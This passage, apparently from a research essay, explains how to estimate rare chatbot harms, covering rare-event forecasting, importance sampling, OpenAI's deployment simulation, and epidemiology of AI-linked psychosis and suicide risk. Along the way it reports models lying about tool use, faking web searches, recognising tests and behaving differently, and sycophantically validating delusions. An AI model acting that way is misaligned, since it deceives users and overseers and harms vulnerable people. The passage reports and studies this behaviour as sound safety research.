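To show that a rate is below 1 in 10 million, a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure. For Model A, the hypothetical chatbot with a billion users, each trial is a whole year of one person's use, because its risk of 1 in 10 million is per user per year. At 26 messages a week, 30 million such years come to about 40 billion messages, or 16 days of all ChatGPT traffic at its 2025 volume. A developer who stopped after 30 million single messages would have shown only that the rate is below 1 in 10 million per message. Since a user sends about 1,350 messages a year, the yearly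 risk per user could still be as high as about 1 in 7,400.

The model also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were 1 in 10 million, it would fail at least once in 95% of tests with 30 million trials. At 1 in 100 million, it would pass about three quarters of the time.

Real tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score bounds the failure rate at about 0.57%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that such a score can still be good evidence when the harm is common. If the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a perfect score shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and for rarer harms it barely shifts them at all.

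Kaur also sets three conditions for applying this to live use. The test prompts must resemble real ones, and the model must do well because it is safe rather than because it has learned to pass the test. The trials must also be roughly independent, so 500 rewordings of one request may provide much less evidence than 500 independent trials.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too small to estimate by plain sampling. Researchers have tried to get around this limit by extrapolating from near misses, by making the rare output more common and correcting the estimate to account for that, and by testing on real conversations.

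### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A test that samples one reply will probably record a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single sampled reply to the query will be a specified unwanted output. Two queries that both pass the one-reply test may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and this difference makes a forecast possible.

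From these probabilities they define several measures of risk for a deployment with n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted output when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one case, except that each query now has its own probability. It can't rise above 100%, so it isn't a population risk. The expected number of unwanted outputs is the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. The aggregate risk is 99.3% when the sum is 5 and practically 100% when it is 5,000, although the second deployment produces 1,000 times as many unwanted outputs.

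A few queries can account for most of the risk. Suppose one query in a set of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10 and the rest have 1 in a million. The expected number of bad outputs is about 0.11, of which 0.1 comes from the single query. A forecast therefore depends on the highest probabilities that will occur in deployment, and a deployment larger than the test is likely to include queries with higher probabilities than any tested.

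Jones and colleagues forecast these with a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. When they plot these against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, the points tend to fall near a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. In the following invented example, the developer tests 1,000 queries and forecasts the rest:

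| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10^−8) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million (10^−6) | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 (10^−4.5) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 (10^−3.4) | Forecast |

When the scores fall on a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion at every step, here by a quarter. Researchers forecast the aggregate risk by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random and putting them into the product formula. The probabilities for ordinary queries come from the test results, and those for the rarest queries come from the line.

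In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From each set, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save time, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

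The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by more than 3,000-fold on average. Forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were somewhat better, with an average error of about 20-fold. Such forecasts can give useful warning of possible trouble, but an expected count with a 20-fold error could not show which of two similar models is safer.

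The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both from one pool. They did not test what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt to the model. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, while a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many queries as a test contains.

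Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the worst-query forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that this can happen because the scores curve upward away from the line, or because deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts cannot reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

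### Making rare outputs more common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure elicitation probabilities for harmful answers of any wording. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. This is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

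weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the unsafe version. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, for a total weight of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original probability of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. In experiments, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

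The researchers also found that single replies can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only the model's most likely reply. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%. The researchers also had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request, the most harmful paraphrase raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700. A developer who measures one wording precisely may therefore still misjudge the risk for the topic by a factor of 10,000.

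The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as ChatGPT. It also estimates only what happens once someone has asked a given question. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of queries and left estimating frequencies under realistic use to future work.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's approach starts from realistic use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays conversations with the current model to forecast how the next one will behave:

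1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

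The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. Williams and colleagues revised them after the model's release, but before looking at the live results.

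The simulation's most favorable result was in predicting whether a category's live rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. When the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's hard prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The comparison that includes smaller changes is closer to the decision a developer faces, because the developer can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold.

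The forecast rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. Many rates barely change between models, so assuming no change can also give a small error. Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, it beat the naive forecast in 8. For instance, it predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 207.

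The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The naive forecast of 11.0 would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live software, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Until they do, a low forecast for a serious harm is hard to rely on.

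Replaying conversations also makes the model less likely to recognize a test and behave differently. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations.

The rule of three still limits the simulation. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, behavior just below that limit would occur about 12,500 times a day. The limit for discovering new kinds of misbehavior is higher, at about 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed their audit would reliably notice a problem only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues recommend other methods for rare catastrophic failures.

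People outside OpenAI can run a rougher version on public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two of the OpenAI researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, and 1.75-fold with recent private data. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, than in the other categories. WildChat contains few such conversations.

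### From bad replies to harmed people

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be a rate of bad replies. To get from there to expected cases, we need one more factor:

expected cases = users × messages per user × rate of bad replies × chance that a bad reply leads to harm

The last factor is the one that none of these forecasts estimates. According to OpenAI's grader, about 5.2 in 100,000 live replies from GPT-5.4 reinforced or escalated a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. If that rate held for 1.2 billion users who each sent 26 messages a week, there would be about 84 million such replies a year. Here is what that would mean under two invented values for the missing factor:

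| Chance that a bad reply leads to serious harm | Expected cases per year | Average yearly risk per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 84 | 7 in 100 million |

A developer could forecast the rate of bad replies to within a factor of 1.5 and still be off by a factor of 100 on the number of people harmed. The harm from a bad reply also differs between categories. Calculator hacking may waste a user's time but will rarely injure anyone, while a single reply that helps someone plan a suicide could contribute to a death.

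For some harms, researchers can take the missing factor from other records. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of copyright violations for a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests that used known tricks to get around its safeguards, about 1% of real queries use such tricks, and roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements end in a lawsuit. Over 3.65 million queries a year, these figures imply about 0.4 lawsuits. At typical damages of around $32,000, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. They present this only as an illustration, partly because most of those tricks are unrelated to copyright. Psychological harm has no equivalent of court records. The closest figure so far is Sharma and colleagues' one in ten for actualized distortion of beliefs, which is itself a judgment from transcripts.

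Individual risk also depends on who receives the bad replies. Like Anthropic's study, these forecasts don't track individual users, so they can't show whether the bad replies are spread across many users or concentrated on a few.

Some harms may occur without any reply that a grader would flag. A user could become dependent on a chatbot over months of conversation in which every answer looks acceptable by itself. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks test only isolated exchanges. OpenAI's simulation includes the earlier conversation but generates and grades only one new reply. Williams and colleagues report that, in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of how often replies break a rule. Those estimates do not cover what happens to the user over time.

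## How much harm the model adds, and to whom

Some of the people who come to harm while using a chatbot would have come to the same harm without it. Their baseline risk is the risk they would face without the model, and their added risk is the risk they face with it minus that baseline. Both can differ between groups of users, so analysts calculate the added cases for each group and then sum them:

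added cases = sum over groups of [group size × (risk with the model − baseline risk)]

The difference in the inner brackets can be negative. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million have a serious mental illness. It raises this group's yearly risk of a psychiatric emergency from 2,000 to 2,010 per 100,000, which adds 1,000 cases. It lowers the risk for the other 90 million from 100 to 99.5 per 100,000, perhaps by easing loneliness, which prevents 450. The net increase is 550 cases. But users have about 290,000 emergencies that year, so blaming the chatbot for all of them would overstate its net effect more than 500-fold.

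The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (actual cases − cases expected without the model) ÷ actual cases

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, half use a chatbot. The yearly risk of some illness is 100 per 100,000 for non-users and, because of the chatbot, 110 per 100,000 for users. That gives 50,000 cases among non-users and 55,000 among users, a total of 105,000. Without the chatbot there would have been 100,000, so it added 5,000 cases, and the attributable fraction is 5,000 ÷ 105,000, or 4.8%. A newspaper could still truthfully report that more than half of the year's patients were chatbot users.

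For smoking, the share of patients who were exposed is a much better guide to how many cases the exposure caused. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that 95% of lung cancer deaths in a study of British civil servants were among smokers. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, so few of those smokers would have died of it if they had not smoked. But if a chatbot multiplies a risk by only 1.1, ten out of eleven cases among its users would have happened without it.

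### Distress in chats and in the general population

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent comes to 1.8 million people at ChatGPT's current size. How many of them ChatGPT put in that state depends on the relative risk, which nobody knows:

| If using ChatGPT multiplies the risk by | People added, out of 1.8 million |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 164,000 |
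| 1.01 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −200,000 |

In the last row, ChatGPT is protective, and 2 million people would have been in that state without it. OpenAI's count would be the same in all four cases.

Comparing the count with the general population can at least show whether it is surprisingly high. About 12.8 million American adults, or 5%, seriously considered suicide in 2023. That is over 30 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures differ in period and definition. Surveys usually cover a year. *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany*, for example, used a 2024 German panel whose members reported whether they had ever seriously thought about taking their own life, and whether this was within the past 12 months. OpenAI counted people who wrote to ChatGPT about a suicide plan or intention within one week.

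To compare the yearly American figure of 5% with OpenAI's weekly figure, we need to know how often people with suicidal thoughts have them. The thoughts usually recur. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a British survey of people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 75% had them at least once a week. Applied to the American 5%, this gives a weekly baseline of about 3.7%. That is probably too high, because most respondents had told a mental health professional about their thoughts and may have been more unwell than average. If each person had the thoughts in only one week of the year, the baseline would be about 0.1% of adults, and OpenAI's figure would look high.

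If 3.7% of users have suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would mean that one in 25 of them told ChatGPT about a plan or intention that week. If only 1% have such thoughts, it would mean about one in seven did. Both rates are plausible, so the count could be this high even if ChatGPT caused none of these cases.

The comparison for psychosis is rougher. Schizophrenia, one of the illnesses that cause psychosis, affects about 1 in 300 people worldwide. If the rate were the same among ChatGPT's users, about 4 million of them would have schizophrenia. That is nearly five times the 840,000 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. But many people with schizophrenia have few symptoms at any given time, and some of the 840,000 are presumably false positives.

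Neither comparison can rule out serious added harm. If ChatGPT had caused 10,000 of those 840,000 cases, the weekly share without it would have been 0.069% instead of 0.070%. No population survey is precise enough to detect that difference.

### Average effects on mental health

Researchers can also compare people who use AI often with people who don't. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of close to 21,000 people, about 10% of whom used AI daily. According to Scimex's *Is AI use linked to depression?*, the daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, and the link was clearest among younger users. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. Depressed people may turn to AI because they are lonely or awake at night.

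Most of the same researchers then followed people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). They analyzed three waves of survey data, from June 2024 to January 2025, as if the data came from a randomized trial. They compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less, weighting the data to make the groups more alike. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. This is good evidence against a large average effect and suggests that the earlier link came mostly from differences between people who use AI and people who don't.

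The study is much weaker evidence about rare harm. If depression scores had risen by 10 points in 5% of frequent users and stayed the same in the rest, the average would have risen by only 0.5 points, which is inside the confidence interval. The researchers also looked for groups that reacted differently and found none. But only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants returned for follow-up. If 15% of those were frequent users, as at the start, there were about 470 of them, and a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would probably have affected none of them. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* quotes the researchers as saying they can't rule out substantial effects in a very small subset of people.

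Randomized trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI, but they are small. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. By the rule of three, even if all 183 people had used the companion and none had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.6%.

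The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found few systematic studies and no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The later evidence on depression supports that conclusion for the average user.

### Psychosis in clinical records

Clinicians can detect harms that are too rare for a trial to pick up. In the Danish study *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, psychiatrists searched the notes of about 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening or consolidating delusions. They also found 32 who had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company or to learn about their illness. These counts don't show how common harm or benefit was, because nobody had systematically asked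 the patients about chatbots.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose records mentioned AI. The researchers judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", 17 had used AI without apparent effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it. In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, they classified the chatbot as an amplifier, meaning that it strengthened distorted ideas the patient already had.

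Amplification is hard to fit into a count of added cases. If a man would have become psychotic anyway, but a chatbot made the episode longer or more dangerous, the formula yields no added case. An analyst would have to count something else, such as weeks of illness or hospital admissions.

Single cases show how hard it is to establish the cause. *You're Not Crazy* reports on a woman who recovered from new-onset psychosis on an antipsychotic drug and then went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Her symptoms later returned. By then her psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant and an antidepressant, and she had lost sleep while traveling. Any of these factors, including the conversations, could have contributed.

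The largest collection of reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts, about half from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. Because people wrote in to report harm, the researchers treat the accounts as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what causes it.

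Both American and British researchers point to the timing of cases. Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, in May 2024. But so did more than half of the study period, so we would expect this even if the rate of cases were constant. Morrin and colleagues found that harm began mainly between April and September 2025. OpenAI had admitted in April that an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. This timing is more suggestive, though use and press coverage were also growing.

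### An estimate of incidence

*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, estimates how common AI psychosis is. Alexander asked 4,156 readers of the blog whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. If each reader had 150 close contacts, as Alexander assumed, the survey covered about 623,400 people. Readers reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000, which Alexander rounds to 1 in 10,000 a year. As a check, readers also counted the people close to them who had an identical twin or were named Michael, and both results came close to the known rates.

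Alexander could classify 60 of the cases from the readers' descriptions:

| The person's history and condition | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had other major risk factors, such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factors, developed odd beliefs but not psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factors, became fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the last row gives a strict estimate of about 1 in 100,000 a year. With six cases, the plausible range, allowing only for chance, is about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000.

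Even the strict estimate may overstate the added risk, because it may include people who would have become ill without chatbots. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, so we would expect roughly 170 first episodes a year among 623,400 people if chatbots did not exist. Many of these people now use chatbots, and some will do so as they become ill. If the six cases in the estimate all arose this way, chatbots added none, but if chatbots caused all six, the attributable fraction would be around 4%. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities, but it makes it unlikely that chatbots have doubled the rate of psychosis, because friends and relatives would have noticed far more cases.

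### Harm prevented

The best evidence of benefit is for chatbots built for therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Eight studies of anxiety showed no benefit.

There is less evidence for general chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a feasibility trial, depression scores fell by 2.5 points among people using ChatGPT and by 2.7 among people using a therapy chatbot. Patients generally need a drop of about 3.3 points to notice a difference. People often get better over time without help, so the chatbots may not have caused all of the drop.

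The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If that were true of even one in 1,000 ChatGPT users, it would be 1.2 million people. But the 3% figure relies on users' beliefs about what would have happened without the app, and the study had no comparison group. The same objection applies to the Human Line Project's reports of harm, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony as proof and dismiss the other.

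A developer that reports only a model's net effect can hide both the harm it causes and the harm it prevents. If a model prevents 2,500 suicide attempts and causes 2,000, the net effect is 500 fewer attempts, and a study of the average effect would show it to be slightly protective. But the 2,000 people it harmed are not the people it helped, and changing the model might protect them without losing the benefit to the others.

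### Rose and the prevention paradox

In most of these studies, the people who came to harm already seemed vulnerable. Geoffrey Rose explained in 1985 why vulnerability may still not be the cause, and why the model may not be safe for everyone else.

Rose distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's incidence rate. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking. They would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because patients would differ from others only in susceptibility. To discover the effect of smoking, they would need to compare this population with one that smoked less. Even where smoking varies, it predicts individual cases poorly. Marmot reports that in the study of civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation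 in who died of lung cancer.

Most users of a chatbot get the same default model, so comparing them with each other may reveal who is susceptible but not whether the model's usual behavior raises everyone's risk. A developer could find out by giving an update to a random half of users first and comparing the two halves.

Rose also showed that low-risk people can account for most cases. In the Down's syndrome data he cited, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of the affected babies because they had 78% of all births. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times that risk but only 13% of the affected babies.

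The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose it has 1 billion users, and 1% of them have an added yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 while the other 99% have an added risk of 1 in 500,000:

- 10 million × 1/10,000 = 1,000 added cases
- 990 million × 1/500,000 = 1,980 added cases

A user in the high-risk group has 50 times the added risk of a user outside it, yet two thirds of the cases occur outside that group. A safeguard that completely protected the high-risk group would leave 1,980 cases. A change to the default model that cut everyone's risk by just over a third would prevent as many cases as that safeguard.

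The drawback is that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Cutting the added risk by a third would reduce a low-risk user's annual risk by 1 in 1.5 million. Few users would notice that benefit, but users might well notice if the chatbot became less pleasant to talk to.

### When an average hides a concentrated risk

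The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose a different chatbot gives 1 million of its billion users an added risk of 1 in 500, and everyone else an added risk of 1 in 10 million. It adds 2,000 cases in the small group and about 100 among the other 999 million. Its average added risk is 1 in 476,000, lower than the first chatbot's 1 in 336,000, but its high-risk users face 20 times the added risk that the first chatbot's high-risk users do.

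The two patterns call for different safeguards. The table compares a targeted safeguard, which reaches 80% of the high-risk group and halves their added risk, with a change to default behavior that cuts everyone's added risk by 20%:

| | Widespread risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Added cases per year | 2,980 | 2,100 |
| Share of cases in the high-risk group | 34% | 95% |
| Cases the targeted safeguard prevents | 400 | 800 |
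| Cases the default change prevents | 596 | 420 |

The targeted safeguard is better when risk is concentrated, and the default change is better when risk is widespread. Targeting also depends on finding the right people. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 10 million of the billion users in either case. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is a link to a helpline, but probably not if it locks people out of their accounts.

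### Differences between users and subjects

It is uncertain which pattern fits real chatbots, partly because researchers have measured differences in exposure and warning signs far more often than differences in added risk.

In Anthropic's study, Sharma and colleagues found that the rate of at least moderate disempowerment potential ranged from under 1% for software to about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, with rates of about 5% for health and for society and culture. Finding where most of the cases are also requires knowing each subject's share of traffic. Software makes up about 40% of Claude's traffic, so a rate just under 1% would produce about as many such conversations as a subject with a rate of 8% and a 5% share.

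The potential for distortion also rose with the user's vulnerability, dependence on Claude and emotional attachment to it. This fits the idea that risk is concentrated, but Claude Opus 4.5 used the same transcript to rate both the user's condition and the potential for distortion. A conversation full of delusional statements could push up both ratings, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

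Most of the evidence on minors concerns how many are exposed. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026). According to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), 19.2% of the 1,009 respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice that year, which implies about 8.2 million people nationally. Nearly two thirds of those who had asked had told nobody, so a safeguard that relies on parents or doctors noticing would miss many of them.

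Serious cases occur among minors. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had stopped sleeping, so the chatbot may not have been the only cause. In the Human Line Project's data, 13 of the 185 accounts (7%) concerned someone under 18. We can't tell whether 7% is high or low without knowing what share of users are under 18.

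Heavy users are more likely to be a high-risk group, but cause and effect are hard to separate. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that emotional conversations appear concentrated among more engaged users. It also cites research in which lonely people turned to AI companions and then withdrew further from other people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that dependence on chatbots correlates with mental health symptoms. In both cases, distress may cause heavy use as well as result from it. Only 42 of the 185 Human Line Project accounts mention intensive use, although others may have left it out.

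People with suicidal thoughts may face more harm than other users of the same product. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Those who had considered suicide in the past year reported more harmful behavior by chatbots and more reliance on them than the others, but similar benefits. These are users' own accounts, but they suggest that an average across all users would understate the risk to this group.

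### Targeted safeguards and default behavior

OpenAI used both kinds of safeguard in 2025. It retrained its default model to respond better to distress and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI estimates that the retraining cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in live conversations about severe mental health symptoms. Nobody has published the effect on the number of people harmed.

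Doctors can focus on people they already know to be at risk. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the psychiatrists behind the Danish study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and recommends that clinicians discuss chatbot use with their patients. However, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis at Vanderbilt were having their first psychotic episode, so a safeguard that depended on an earlier diagnosis of psychosis would have missed most of them.

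A chatbot can instead respond to what someone writes, without diagnosing them. But the people at highest risk may not want the response. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more serious participants' conditions were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis, for instance by involving emergency services. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. If escalation drives such users to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, it could increase their risk.

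Changing the default model doesn't require identifying anyone. Participants in the same survey ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests a less flattering model wouldn't necessarily put them off. But ordinary feedback may lead developers away from such a model. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so training a model to maximize approval could raise the risk for everyone.

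The default also has to be safe in the version most people use. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often responded inappropriately to psychotic messages. GPT-5 did better than the free product most people used, but people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. A developer that offers its safest model only to subscribers may therefore leave out the users who most need it.

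Rose warned that population-wide measures can do harm, because a small risk to each person can outweigh a small benefit. In one trial, a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. Rose was therefore more willing to presume that a measure is safe when it removes a harmful exposure than when it adds a new treatment. By that reasoning, a developer needs less evidence to withdraw an update that made a model flatter its users than to have the model question a billion people about their mental health.

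## Harm to people who are not users, and single large events

A model could be dangerous even if its developer protected every user, because some users harm other people with it. The chance of harm per user is a poor measure of this danger, because the victims are other people and nearly all users are harmless.

### Who gets hurt in reported incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection, and recorded by hand who was harmed and what went wrong. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake. The most common failure was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents (40%). False statements that a model presented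 as fact contributed to 56.

Those false statements were the most frequent failure when the victims were users, and a developer can test for them before release. When the victims were other people, the problem was usually something a user had chosen to do. Li and colleagues argue that tests of a model's capabilities therefore mostly address harms to users. They add that users benefit from the technology at little risk to themselves, so developers have little incentive to protect everyone else.

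An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that most incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute this contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. Part of the contrast may come from the method, since the earlier researchers had language models classify the incidents.

The 499 incidents probably overstate the share of harm that falls on non-users. Deepfakes attract news coverage, while slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which fall largely on users, rarely appear because both databases define an incident as a single event. The same caution applies to the eightfold rise in reports of malicious use since 2022, which Booth describes as the largest for any kind of incident.

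### Calculating harm from misuse

A misuse calculation starts from the people who intend harm:

added victims = malicious users × attempts each × added chance of success × victims per success

Like added risk, the added chance of success is the chance with the model minus the chance without it.

Suppose a model has 1 billion users, of whom 200 use it to defraud pensioners. Each makes 50 attempts a year. The model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%, and each success costs 10 people their savings. The model then adds 200 × 50 × 0.02 × 10 = 2,000 victims a year. How serious that looks depends on the denominator. In the table, users send 1,350 messages a year, as in the earlier examples, and all the victims belong to one pension scheme with 400,000 members:

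| Denominator | Added victims per unit |
|---|---|
| Messages | 1 in 675 million |
| Users | 1 in 500,000 |
| Members of the pension scheme | 1 in 200 |
| Malicious users | 10 each |

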